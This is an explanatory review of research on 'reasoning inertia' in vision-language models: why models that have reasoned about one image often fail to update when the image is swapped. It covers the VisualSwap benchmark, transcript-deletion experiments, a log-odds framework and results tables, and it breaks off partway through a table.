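# Does written reasoning stop multimodal models from updating on new visual evidence?

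## The claim and the explanations that compete with it

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. People use them to read charts, check documents and solve geometry problems from a diagram. Many of these models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought or reasoning text. Developers train some models, known as thinking models, to write a lot of it before every answer. Instruct models are trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length, though they also reason in writing when a user asks.

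Written reasoning often improves a model's answers, but it may also make them harder to change. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the image after a model had reasoned about it. Accuracy on the new image fell by up to 60 percentage points, which they attributed to "reasoning inertia". That term describes the behaviour but doesn't explain it. The behaviour could have at least six different causes, which call for different remedies.

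### How the reasoning gets into the answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented inside the model by a vector. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, describe the usual way of adding images. A vision encoder turns the picture into a series of feature vectors, one per patch. A small network called a projector then maps each of these into the space that the text tokens occupy. The language model receives a single sequence, image tokens and text tokens together, and computes a probability for every token that could come next:

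p(next token | image tokens, text so far) = softmax(W·h)

The model's last layer holds a vector h at the current position. A matrix W converts h into one score per vocabulary entry, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the computation again.

"Text so far" includes everything the model has already written, so the final answer is conditioned on the image, the question and several hundred or several thousand tokens of the model's own prose. The formula does not distinguish between a fact the model can read from the image now and one it wrote down earlier.

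A model might be shown a diagram of two angles on a straight line, one labelled 60°, and asked for the other. It writes that the marked angle is 60°, that angles on a straight line add up to 180°, and that the answer is therefore 180° − 60° = 120°. An experimenter then replaces the diagram with one that is identical except that the label reads 50°, leaves the written reasoning in place, and lets the model continue. The right answer is now 130°. If the model says 120°, it has given the prior answer, which is the one that fitted the earlier image.

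Nearly all the direct evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the experiment, a model must continue its own unfinished text with a different image in place of the original. Shi and colleagues left out closed models because they don't support this.

The claim that written reasoning stops a model from updating has three parts, and some can be true without the others. The first is that the text influences the answer, so that the model answers 120° more often with the reasoning in place than without it. The second is that this influence comes from the reasoning itself (the label, the rule and the subtraction) and not only from the closing words "the answer is 120°". The third and strongest is that the text weakens the model's response to visual evidence, so that the 50° label changes the answer less than it would if the model had written nothing. A study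 can establish the first part without establishing the third, because text that makes 120° more likely will produce more wrong answers even if the new label has as much effect as it would without the text.

Most of the terms for measuring this come from *Recompute or Reuse?* (Fan, Fu and colleagues, 2026). Evidence-bearing text is the part of the reasoning that states observations, quantities, relations and deductions. The answer span is the part that states the final answer. The visual update rate is the share of trials in which the model gives the answer that fits the current image (130°), and the prior-answer rate is the share in which it gives the prior answer (120°). The two rates may not add up to 100%, because the model may give a third answer, such as 140°. The answer margin is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to "130°", minus the same average for "120°".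 The margin can change substantially before the answer does, so it can detect influence that the two rates miss.

### Failure to see the image

The model may be unable to read the new label, and this explanation must be ruled out first. Li and colleagues call this a perception failure and distinguish it from a utilization failure, in which the visual information is present inside the model but does not determine the answer.

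To tell the two apart, they tried to redraw pictures from a model's internal state. They froze three small models, took only the image tokens from the final layer, and trained a separate decoder to turn those tokens back into an image. The test pictures showed animals with the wrong number of legs, and all three models score close to zero on this set. The decoder had trained only on ordinary photographs, so it had not learned to draw extra legs. Two people then counted the legs in the redrawn pictures and found the altered count in 93.4% to 97.8% of cases, depending on the model. The information was therefore still present at the final layer, even though the models answered with the usual number.

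Li and colleagues also presented the same odd fact either as a picture or as a sentence, and told six models to go by it or to ignore it. Models told to go by the evidence did so 73.9% of the time when it was a sentence and 45.7% of the time when it was a picture. Models told to ignore it did so about equally often in both forms (69.5% and 68.9%). Some of the gap is to be expected, because the sentence states the answer and the picture needs interpreting. But the models do seem to take in the information from the picture. Setting a single learned direction in their internal state, with no instruction in the prompt, raised the share of items on which they could both follow and disregard the picture from 14.7% to 37.7%. A random direction lowered it to 5.9%.

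Other work suggests the same. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) raised the possibility that the problem arises after the model has perceived the image. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) studied four models and concluded that they have access to the visual evidence but lack the step that connects it to a decision.

This does not fully cover the angle problem. Li and colleagues chose leg counts and colours because they are coarse features and vision encoders tend to drop fine detail, but a small "50°" beside a line is fine detail. For diagrams, the better safeguard is Fan and colleagues' rule of including a pair of images only if the model answers correctly on the earlier image and, with no earlier text in view, on the current one. A model that passes can read the 50° label. It may still read the label less well after two thousand tokens of reasoning, a possibility covered by one of the explanations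 below.

### Six explanations

A standing preference is a leaning towards one answer before the model has written anything. In the angle problem, it might come from textbooks, where 60° and 120° appear far more often than 130°. The model would show this preference even when given only the 50° diagram, and deleting the earlier reasoning would not remove it.

Ling, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, show what such a preference looks like with no earlier text in the picture. They used images that contradict common sense, such as a chair floating in mid-air, and asked where the chair was. For each item they drew eight separate samples, every one starting from a blank page. About 87.5% of the samples for the chair put it on the floor, and about 12.5% said correctly that it was floating. Their measure, prior-lock@k, is the probability that k samples drawn from the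 set all give the commonsense answer. If p of n samples do so, then for one item

prior-lock@k = C(p, k) / C(n, k)

where C(p, k) counts the ways of choosing k samples out of p. Seven commonsense answers out of eight give 0.875 for k = 1, 0.75 for k = 2, and zero for k = 8, because one sample escaped. Over the whole set and three models, going from one sample to eight cut prior-lock by 14 to 18 points and raised the chance of at least one correct answer by 15 to 22 points.

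Ling and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the evidence and then override it. The sampling result alone does not establish this, because the questions are multiple choice and random guessing would sometimes produce the right answer in eight tries. Their breakdown of the errors is better evidence. One model got 132 of 285 items wrong and chose the commonsense option in 109 of those cases, compared with about 44 if its errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options. Asking the model to describe the relevant detail before answering corrected 35 of the 132 errors. The model therefore does systematically favor the commonsense option, but about three quarters of the errors remained after this prompt, and some of those may be misperception.

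In the wrong samples, the reasoning text describes the chair as "resting on its legs" on a rug that it does not touch. Here the preference seems to come first, and the written observations follow it. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern without images. Language models that answered a question wrongly with no reasoning often reached the same wrong answer after reasoning in full. Someone who saw only the finished text might blame the reasoning for the error. Preferences also don't always go against the image. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) describes models that rely on the image even when the task asks for ordinary knowledge instead.

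The simplest way earlier text could matter is that the model anchors on the answer span, repeating "the answer is 120°" because those words are in its context. If so, the derivation has no effect. Removing the closing sentence that states the answer should let the model update on new visual evidence, and a bare "120°" with no working should make it just as resistant to updating as a page of geometry with the same answer.

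Stale-evidence reuse predicts nearly the opposite. The model computes a new answer, but it starts from "the marked angle is 60°" in its own text and never goes back to the diagram. Deleting the final answer would help little, because 180 − 60 still gives 120. Deleting the sentence about the 60° label, along with the steps that repeat it, should help a lot. If that sentence were changed to say 70°, the model should answer 110°, which fits neither picture. Fan and colleagues call this a textual shortcut.

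Commitment is harder to define, partly because the word has several uses. Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, call a model committed once a wrong option takes the lead during the reasoning and keeps it to the end. That describes a stable preference, which could have any source. The strong part of the claim depends on a narrower sense, in which commitment reduces the model's response to contrary evidence by more than the information in the earlier text accounts for. After settling on 120°, the model would give the 50° label less weight than if it had read the same facts without settling on an answer.

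*Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* reports this behavior in people. Participants judged two successive streams of evidence, and on some trials they had to make a choice after the first. On those trials, they gave the second stream less weight in their final estimate, in both a numerical task and a perceptual one.

The closest counterpart in language models comes from *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025). They asked models text-only questions about the latitude of cities, with two options each. They then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx", and added advice attributed to a fictional second model with a stated accuracy. Gemma 3 12B changed its mind in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it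 was visible. The visible answer gave the model no information it had not already worked out, which suggests that seeing it made the model more committed. However, contrary advice changed the model's confidence more than it would have changed an ideal Bayesian observer's. The model was stubborn because seeing its own answer gave that answer a fixed boost, not because it gave new evidence less weight.

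Another possible explanation is the length of the text rather than its content. At each step, a model divides its attention among all the earlier tokens, using weights that sum to one. The number of image tokens stays fixed while the text grows, so the image's share tends to shrink, as *Look on Demand* (2026) points out. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found that attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined, and *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) reports the same imbalance in long reasoning. If this explanation is right, two pages of text about something else should reduce accuracy as much as two pages of geometry. The errors should also scatter, or follow any bias the model already has, instead of clustering at 120°.

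Finally, relying on earlier notes may be a sensible strategy. Outside experiments, the image is not normally replaced halfway through a solution, so a model's notes normally refer to the image it still has. Rereading them takes less computation than starting again and is often safer. *GeoReason* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which removing the image midway through the reasoning lowered accuracy on a hard set of visual mathematics problems only from 43.1% to 40.9%. That analysis treats the small drop as a sign of visual forgetting, but it is equally consistent with the first half of the reasoning having already recorded what the problem needed. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Access Boundaries in Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, pose the open question of whether the reasoning needs continued access to the image tokens or works on visual information already taken in.

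If reasonable trust is the explanation, a model should drop its notes once it has grounds to doubt them. Shi and colleagues found that most of the lost accuracy returns when the user explicitly tells the model to look again, which fits this prediction. The explanation fits less well when a model writes "let me check the figure again" and then keeps using 60°.

### A log-odds model

A small formula keeps these possibilities apart. Let L be the log-odds of the current answer over the prior answer, which in the example is the logarithm of P(130°)/P(120°). Then write

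L = b + t + w·v

The term b is the model's standing preference, which is negative if the model leans towards 120° by default. The term t is the pull of the earlier text, which is negative here and zero when there is no earlier text. The strength of the visual evidence, v, can be defined as how much the current image shifts the log-odds when nothing else is in the context. The weight w is the fraction of that shift that remains when the earlier text is present, so it equals one if the image counts for as much as it did alone.

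A standing preference changes b, stale evidence and anchoring on the answer span both change t, and commitment lowers w. The table uses invented numbers to show why we cannot tell these explanations apart from one measurement. Its last three columns give the probability that the model says 130° rather than 120°.

| Source of the error | b | t | w | No earlier text, v = 3 | Earlier text, v = 3 | Earlier text, v = 6 |
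|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing preference | −4.5 | 0 | 1 | 18% | 18% | 82% |
| Stale evidence | −0.5 | −4 | 1 | 92% | 18% | 82% |
| Commitment, with some pull from the text | −0.5 | −2 | 1/3 | 92% | 18% | 38% |

With the earlier text in place and an image of ordinary clarity, all three models give the right answer 18% of the time. Removing the text reveals the standing preference. A stronger image separates stale evidence from commitment, because it corrects the answer when the problem is stale evidence but mostly fails to when the problem is commitment. A full test has to vary the image's strength, v, while holding the text fixed.

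The admission rule of Fan and colleagues would exclude the first row, because that model fails on the current image even without any written reasoning. The rule would still admit a model with a milder preference, such as one with b = −2 and v = 3, which gives L = 1. A text pull of only −1.5 is then enough to change that model's answer. Part of the apparent effect of the reasoning in such a case comes from a preference the model already had.

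In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) report evidence for the additive form. They gave four open-weight models 2,765 questions, each with a passage supporting one answer and an image supporting another. They blurred the images and scrambled words in the passages to varying degrees, and measured each model's leaning from the question alone, the text alone and the image alone. A weighted sum of these leanings, fitted only on cases where at most one source was degraded, predicted the models' leanings when both were degraded. It explained 80% to 86% of the variance in three models and 69% in the fourth. Adding an interaction between the two sources improved the fit by at most 0.1 percentage points.

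Their results also show that a model can follow text even when its w is not low. On clean inputs, the passages supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the images, largely because a passage states its answer outright. Two of the four models, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V, gave visual evidence more weight than text on every dataset, but Qwen3.5 still leaned towards the text on one of them because t was large enough to outweigh the effect of w. Reasoning text also states its answer outright, so the same could easily happen after an image swap.

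This setting differs from the angle problem, however, because the passages came from outside the models, which had not reached any conclusions through their own reasoning. Commitment would be an interaction in which a model's own earlier reasoning lowers the weight on the image. Borrowed passages produced almost no interaction, but a model's own conclusions still might. The measurements are also approximate. Barua and colleagues, like Fan and colleagues, average log-probabilities over the tokens of each answer, which gives a value close to a log-odds but not exactly one.

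Reasonable trust and stale evidence both enter through t, but they differ in whether t is the right size. A transcript that is nearly always accurate should have a strong pull, and that pull should fade once the model learns that the image has changed. Loss of attention and commitment both enter through w. Making the image clearer will not separate them, because both weaken the model's response to a clearer image. Padding the context with an equally long text that takes no position on the angle should separate them, because such text can draw attention away from the image but gives the model nothing to commit to.

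## Replacing the image after the model has reasoned

The angle problem resembles a real item in VisualSwap, an image-swap test that Shi and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested 15 open-weight models on 800 pairs of images, and their results are the most direct evidence on how models behave when the image no longer matches what they have written.

### How the test works

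The 800 pairs form a benchmark called VS-Bench. Its questions come in equal numbers from four older benchmarks: MathVista (charts, plots and other mathematical pictures), MathVerse (geometry problems that depend on the diagram), MathVision (competition mathematics) and MMMU-Pro (expert-level questions from many disciplines). For each question, annotators found the detail that decides the answer and edited it with Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, so that the question still made sense but had a different answer. Paired images have the same resolution, so a model turns both into the same number of tokens. They also look alike, with an average score of 0.86 on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity on which identical images score 1.

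The model receives the edited picture first and the benchmark's original second. This order may make the test slightly easier, because the originals are public and a model may have been trained on them and their answers.

The model first receives the edited picture and the question and writes a full response, ending in an answer. The experimenters then build a new input, with the new picture and the same question in the user's turn. They start the model's turn with its whole response to the edited picture, followed by a sentence beginning "Wait, let me check the figure again". The model then continues writing that turn.

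The software processes this input from scratch, so no trace of the old picture remains in the model's internal state. The model also recomputes its representation of every word of the old reasoning with the new picture in view. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) instead replaces only the stored image states and keeps text states computed from the old picture. In VisualSwap, the old reasoning can affect what the model does with the new picture after encoding it, but not the encoding itself, because the picture comes first and each token can draw only on the tokens before it.

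The new image therefore takes the old one's place in the sequence, before the reasoning, even though it is supplied after the reasoning is written.

### How far accuracy falls

Shi and colleagues compare a model's accuracy when it sees only the new picture with its accuracy when that picture replaces another after the model has reasoned. In the table, the first number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. A second number, as in A22B, is how many billion parameters it uses for each token.

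| Model | Instruct: alone → after swap (%) | Drop (points) | Thinking: alone → after swap (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1 → 46.6 | 22.5 | 76.0 → 36.6 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6 → 61.8 | 17.9 | 84.9 → 36.6 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 70.5 → 49.6 | 20.9 | 81.1 → 26.6 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 81.1 → 61.3 | 19.9 | 88.8 → 34.1 | 54.6 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B | 63.3 → 29.0 | 34.3 | 79.9 → 19.6 | 60.3 |
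| Kimi-VL-A3B | 48.4 → 21.4 | 27.0 | 69.8 → 27.4 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (Thinking: OpenVLThinker) | 48.6 → 29.4 | 19.3 | 50.4 → 28.6 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (Thinking: VL-Rethinker) | 48.6 → 29.4 | 19.3 | 56.8 → 27.5 | 29.3 |

Every model gets worse, and in every family the thinking models decline more. Shi and colleagues describe thinking models as nearly three times as vulnerable, which is about right for the three largest Qwen3-VL models but not in general. Across all 15 models, the average drop is 43.8 points for thinking models and 23.1 for instruct models, a ratio of 1.9. The ERNIE comparison is also less reliable than it appears, because the download link listed for its instruct version leads to a base model.

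OpenVLThinker, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with extra training in reasoning, is the clearest exception. Its accuracy falls only 2.5 points more than the parent model's. It keeps 57% of its original accuracy and the parent model keeps 60%, so the small difference isn't just because OpenVLThinker had less accuracy to lose. VL-Rethinker, another version of the same model, keeps 48%. Training a model to reason therefore doesn't always make the problem much worse. The larger thinking models may differ in how long they reason, how they were trained, or both.

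Shi and colleagues also conclude that scale doesn't help, and that larger models often do worse. For the thinking models, much of this apparent disadvantage comes from measuring the drop in points. Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B both score 36.6% after the swap, but the 32B model drops more because it started higher. Among the instruct models, the 32B and 235B versions score about 15 points higher after the swap than the 8B version.

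The drop also varies by benchmark. Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking falls from 96.5% to 22.5% on MathVerse but only from 91.0% to 53.5% on MMMU-Pro. For all four Qwen3-VL thinking models, the more similar a benchmark's image pairs are, the larger the drop. This may be because the models sometimes detect an obvious change. But the four benchmarks also differ in many other ways, and the instruct models don't follow the same order.

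### Checks on the result

The new pictures might be harder than the originals. To test this, Shi and colleagues ran every model on both pictures of each pair with no earlier text, and the averages differed by at most 6.3 points. This rules out a general difference in difficulty, but a model may still be unable to solve both pictures in a particular pair. Fan and colleagues reran the experiment on the same benchmark and kept only the combinations of model and pair in which the model could solve both pictures, which were 4,159 of 12,800.

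Two column headings in the original comparison are probably swapped. Shi and colleagues define base accuracy as accuracy on the new picture, but their base figures match the column labelled as the old picture. In a separate breakdown, they count how many old pictures each model solved at first. For Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking, the count is 675 of 800, or 84.4%, which is the figure in the column labelled as the new picture. The same is true of the other three models in the breakdown, so the base accuracies probably do refer to the new picture, as defined. If they don't, no model's drop changes by more than 6.3 points.

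Five volunteers each looked at 50 pairs of pictures and found the decisive difference every time. The differences are therefore visible, but the volunteers saw both pictures and knew that something had changed, while the models had only one picture and a confident description of the other.

The wording of the added sentence makes little difference. Across ten phrasings, the four models tested averaged between 36.5% and 59.1%, with standard deviations of 3.1 to 4.9 points. The paper's text gives these deviations as 1.1 or less, which contradicts its table, but even the larger values are small compared with most of the drops. Fan and colleagues also tried ten phrasings, with similar results. When they then replaced the sentence with "Let me continue the reasoning," the visual update rate changed by no more than 0.8 points. Whether a model says it will check the figure appears to have almost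 no effect on whether it does.

Adding a sentence by hand could still put the model in an unnatural position. But thinking models write such sentences themselves in 93% to 97% of responses, and instruct models do so about 90% of the time when a system prompt encourages it. When Shi and colleagues swapped the picture at one of these natural points, the thinking models scored about the same as before (35.2% and 35.3%). The instruct models did worse, with the 8B version falling from 46.6% to 34.9%. Thinking models normally reason at length and then give a short answer, so a sentence added after that answer might leave them no room to think again. Swapping the picture in the middle of the reasoning does leave them room, and they still fail.

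Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking solved 675 of the old pictures, but got the new one wrong in 447 of those cases (66%). The instruct version got the new picture wrong in 33% of the cases where it had solved the old one. The failures therefore don't come mainly from questions that were always too hard for the model.

The same model also failed on both pictures in 80 cases, and in 72 of them it made the same mistake twice. Shi and colleagues take this as direct evidence that the model is anchored to its earlier reasoning. The evidence is less direct than that, because a model that misunderstands a question may make the same mistake on both pictures even without its earlier reasoning. Testing the model on the new picture without that reasoning would show how often this happens.

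In a final check, the experimenters swapped in an unrelated picture. The question then had no right answer, so they counted how often the model noticed the change and refused or revised its answer. Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking did so 35.6% of the time, and the instruct version did so 70.4% of the time. Difficulty with fine detail can't explain these results. However, an unrelated picture contains no evidence for a different answer, so the test doesn't show how models would respond to clearer evidence that the angle is 50°.

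### Keeping only part of the reasoning

Shi and colleagues also varied how much of the old response they kept before the swap. For Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking, averaging the four benchmarks gives these accuracies:

| Share of the old response kept | 0% | 25% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the new picture | 88.8% | 67.5% | 40.8% | 34.1% |

The instruct version declines less steeply, from 81.1% to 76.5%, 64.1% and 61.3%. The decline is nearly steady throughout, though on MMMU-Pro the instruct version gains three points when the last quarter of the text is added.

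Adding the first 25% of the text lowers the thinking model's accuracy by 21 points, and adding the last 25% lowers it by less than 7. A response normally states its final answer in the last part. If the model were only repeating its closing words, most of the drop should come there, so these figures are evidence against anchoring on the answer span as the whole explanation. They don't exclude it, because thinking models often write down a likely answer early and then check it. The 0% figure is the model's ordinary accuracy on the new picture, without the sentence about checking, so the 21-point drop follows two changes, adding that sentence and adding the first 25% of the text.

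More text means more false statements about the picture, more steps built on them and a longer context, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Fan and colleagues found the same association without cutting any text. When they grouped each model's responses by length, the prior answer appeared after 31% of responses in the shortest quarter and 46% in the longest. But the longer responses may also have been to harder questions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length either.

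### When the user asks the model to look again

Shi and colleagues found that a new user message can restore most of the accuracy lost when the image is replaced, and this result limits the claim more than any other. They closed the model's old response and added the user message "Check the image again and re-examine." The new image stayed in the same place, before the old reasoning. Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking's accuracy rose from 34.1% to 85.4%, 3.4 points below its accuracy with no earlier text. Attention to the image also rose more than it did after the model's own sentence about checking.

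To find out which part of this change matters, they compared five conditions.

| What follows the old reasoning | 8B Instruct | 8B Thinking | 235B Instruct | 235B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own sentence about checking | 46.6 | 36.6 | 61.3 | 34.1 |
| An odd warning that the image does not match, in the model's turn | 48.4 | 43.3 | 63.1 | 47.8 |
| A random string of characters, in the model's turn | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
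| An empty user turn | 48.6 | 33.3 | 64.0 | 37.9 |
| A user turn asking the model to look again | 58.2 | 67.5 | 77.9 | 85.4 |

The markers of a new turn have little effect without a message. A request to look again also has little effect when it is written as if the model had said it, and an explicit warning written that way helps only the thinking models, by 7 to 14 points. Shi and colleagues conclude that a new turn and a meaningful message are both needed. The models broke down completely after the random string, so their scores of zero don't show whether surprise alone would make a working model look again.

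None of the five conditions puts a neutral message, such as "please continue", in the user's turn, so it is unclear whether the model needs a request to look or would respond to any user message. A request to re-examine is also a hint that the first answer was wrong, because users tend to make one when they have spotted a mistake. The hint alone can't account for 85.4%, since the model has to read the picture to know which answer to switch to. Still, giving the same instruction with an unchanged picture would show how often it makes models abandon correct answers.

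If the recovery is real, the old text doesn't permanently stop the model from using the image, since the model can use it again with the same text in the context and the image in the same position. A loss of attention caused automatically by the text's length would not disappear when the user's message made the text slightly longer. In the log-odds model, that message must either reduce the influence of the old text, t, or restore the weight on the image, w. Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which. The result is consistent with reasonable trust in earlier notes, but also with a form of commitment that lasts only while the model is continuing its own response.

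The models' chat templates, the scripts that turn a conversation into a single input, could change this reading. Shi and colleagues say they kept the old response in full, but they used the official templates, and some templates for thinking models delete earlier thinking when a new user turn begins. If that happened here, part of the recovery would come from removing the text, which would help explain why thinking models recover most. Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct, which has no separate thinking to delete, regained only about half of what it had lost.

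Fan and colleagues got mixed results when they repeated the question and included the new picture in a new user turn, after the old reasoning. Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking gave the current answer in only 22.6% of cases, compared with 15.8% when it continued its own response. It gave the prior answer in 7.0% of cases in the new turn, compared with 56.2% in the continued response. About 70% of its responses in the new turn matched neither answer, so the new turn seems to have made the model much less likely to repeat the old answer without making it much more likely to give the right one.

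Many of these responses may have been unfinished. Fan and colleagues limited outputs to 256 tokens in another experiment, and a thinking model that started reasoning again under such a limit would often run out of tokens before answering. Their models do seem to have had less room to reason, or a stricter judge, than Shi and colleagues' models. Based on the accuracies Shi and colleagues report, Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking should solve both pictures in at least 530 of the 800 pairs, but only 380 pairs passed Fan and colleagues' check.

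They also tried adding a user turn that told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer from the current image only. The update rate rose by 3 points, which is within the margin of error, and the prior-answer rate rose by 19 points. This was a rough screen with rule-based scoring, which disagreed with their main judge on about a quarter of outputs across their later tests. Even so, the result suggests that adding a user turn isn't a reliable fix for smaller models.

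### What the model has to notice

In ordinary use, new evidence arrives after the old. A user sends a corrected chart, or a camera supplies its next frame, and the input shows that something has changed. VisualSwap instead replaces the old picture with the new one, so the input looks exactly as it would if the diagram had always shown 50° and the model had misread it as 60°. The test therefore measures whether a model catches false statements in its own response. That ability is important, but a model could lack it and still update well when a new picture is added after the old one.

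The false transcript could also make the test unrepresentative, since models rarely misread a picture so completely and then reason so coherently from the mistake. Fan and colleagues checked this with real errors and found that the effect doesn't depend on swapping pictures. They collected questions that four Qwen3-VL models had answered wrongly on unaltered pictures, and asked the models to reconsider with or without the faulty reasoning in view. Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking corrected 25.6% of its errors with the reasoning in view and 52.0% without it. The gap for the other three models was 18 to 25 percentage points.

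Some reliance on the old text is sensible here, but perhaps not this much. The old reading of the diagram and a fresh one would come from the same model, so neither is obviously more reliable. If the two conflict, a careful reader would look more closely or treat them as about equally likely. Shi and colleagues report only whether the final answer was right, so their figures don't show how often models follow the old text. Fan and colleagues measured this across 16 models continuing their own response, and found an average prior-answer rate of 78.8% and an average update rate of 14.3%. Most of the errors therefore repeated the prior answer, whereas errors caused by distraction would be more scattered.

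Those averages need some caution because the paper contains conflicting figures for the same layout. In one experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct gave the prior answer in 27.6% of cases. In another, editing the reasoning lowered its prior-answer rate by 73 points, so the rate was at least 73% before the edit. The two sets of pairs are almost the same size and passed similar checks. Comparisons within each experiment are more reliable than the absolute rates.

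VisualSwap also keeps the reasoning and the final answer together, so apart from the partial evidence on retained length, it can't distinguish anchoring on the answer span from reusing stale evidence.

### Newer and closed models

Fan and colleagues tested 16 models, including several newer than those in the original study. With a new user turn, the Qwen3.5 models gave the current answer in 82% to 88% of cases, Qwen3.6-27B in 85.5% and the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B in 88.0%. The Instruct version of Qwen3-VL-8B did so in 44.9% of cases and the Thinking version in 22.6%. Larger models did better in all five families where Fan and colleagues could compare sizes. But the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models ran with thinking switched off, so these results don't show whether newer thinking models still have the problem.

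Shi and colleagues couldn't run the main test on closed models, so they gave Gemini 3 Flash Preview only the user-turn version, with a summary of its thinking in place of the hidden original. It scored 86.1%, compared with 88.5% when given only the pictures. In a related test without an image swap, *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that misleading text lowered accuracy less in closed models than in open ones.

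*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to a replication on closed models. It introduced 687 pairs of pictures in which a small edit changes the answer to the same question. Models saw the two pictures either in separate calls or one after the other in the same conversation. The table gives the share of pairs in which a model answered correctly for both pictures.

| Model | Separate calls (%) | Same conversation (%) |
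|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.2 | 49.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1 | 76.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.5 | 27.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.3 | 27.7 |
| GPT-4o | 23.3 | 31.0 |

Here the second picture arrives openly and after the first answer, as it would in ordinary use, and some models still do much worse. Others hardly change, and GPT-4o improves. The conversation doesn't cause all of the repeated answers. Even when it saw the pictures in separate calls, GPT-5-mini gave the same answer to both in 27.6% of the pairs where it got at least one right. In the conversation it repeated its first answer 48.4% of the time, but Zhu and colleagues calculate that rate over a different set of pairs, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. They also told the models to answer first, so a large drop, such as Qwen3.6-Plus's, can occur without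 a long written derivation before the answer.

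## Removing parts of the earlier reasoning

VisualSwap shows that old text affects the answer but not which words are responsible. Fan and colleagues investigated this by deleting different parts of the transcript. For the angle problem, one version of their test would delete "the marked angle is 60°" and the subtraction that follows from it. Another would delete only "the answer is 120°", and a control would delete remarks unrelated to angles. If one deletion moves the model much further towards 130° than the others, the deleted words were mostly responsible for keeping it at 120°.

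### A matched design with three measures

Fan and colleagues used the 800 image pairs that Shi and colleagues published and the same swap procedure, but could edit the transcript before the model continued it. Each comparison changes only the transcript and keeps the model, image, question and prompt the same.

The 16 open-weight models come from the Qwen, Gemma, Kimi and InternVL families, and most have between 4 and 32 billion parameters. A pair counts only if the model can solve both images on its own, so the number of eligible pairs ranges from 60 for the base version of Gemma 4 12B to 469 for Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking. As a result, the results are much more precise for some models than for others.

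Two of the three measures describe what the model writes. Let J(r, a) be 1 if response r gives answer a, and 0 otherwise. Over N eligible trials, with current answer y and prior answer y⁻,

visual update rate = (1/N) Σ J(rᵢ, yᵢ)

prior-answer rate = (1/N) Σ J(rᵢ, yᵢ⁻)

A larger language model, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Instruct, receives each response without the image and checks separately whether it matches each of the two answers. In about 1% of trials, the response matched both answers and counted towards both rates.

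The answer margin doesn't depend on what the model writes. The software feeds the model each candidate answer and reads off the probability of every token in it. For an answer a with |a| tokens, the score is

ℓ(a) = (1/|a|) Σ log p(aₜ | context, earlier tokens of a)

and the margin is m = ℓ(y) − ℓ(y⁻). A positive margin favors 130° and a negative one favors 120°. Averaging over tokens keeps a longer answer from losing simply because it has more of them. When both answers are single tokens, raising m by 2 multiplies the odds of the current answer over the prior one by e², or about 7.4.

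### The old reasoning without any image

Before deleting any text, Fan and colleagues removed the image. The models saw only the question and their earlier reasoning, followed by the question again in a new user turn. The prior-answer rate was 53.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking, 92.7% for the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B and 97.2% for Kimi-VL Instruct, the three models highlighted in the main paper. The highest rate among all 16 models was 99.2%.

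The old reasoning is therefore enough to produce the old answer. This is reasonable when the model has no picture, because it has nothing else to go on. It would be a fault if the model kept relying on the text when it also had the picture.

Across the 16 models, those that repeated the prior answer more often without an image also tended to give the current answer more often with one, with a correlation of about 0.8 when calculated from the published table. Qwen3.5-9B repeated the prior answer in 99.2% of trials without an image and gave the current answer in 86.8% of trials with one. Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking had the lowest rate without an image and also updated least with one. Relying on notes when there is no image therefore isn't a sign that a model will ignore an image when it has one.

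Because this test used a new user turn, its rates aren't comparable with those of the deletion experiments, in which the models continue their own responses.

### Deleting the evidence, the answer or neither

To divide a transcript, a program first finds the answer span by looking for phrases such as "the answer is". If it finds none and the transcript has more than two sentences, it uses the last sentence as the answer span. It then labels each remaining sentence as evidence-bearing if the sentence contains a number, a mathematical symbol, an option letter or a word from two fixed lists. The lists include "image", "line", "left" and "red", as well as "so", "because" and "answer".

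The table gives averages over the 16 models. The margin column shows the change from the full transcript, where a positive number means a shift toward the current answer.

| What the experimenters removed | Change in margin | Current answer (%) | Prior answer (%) | Neither (%) |
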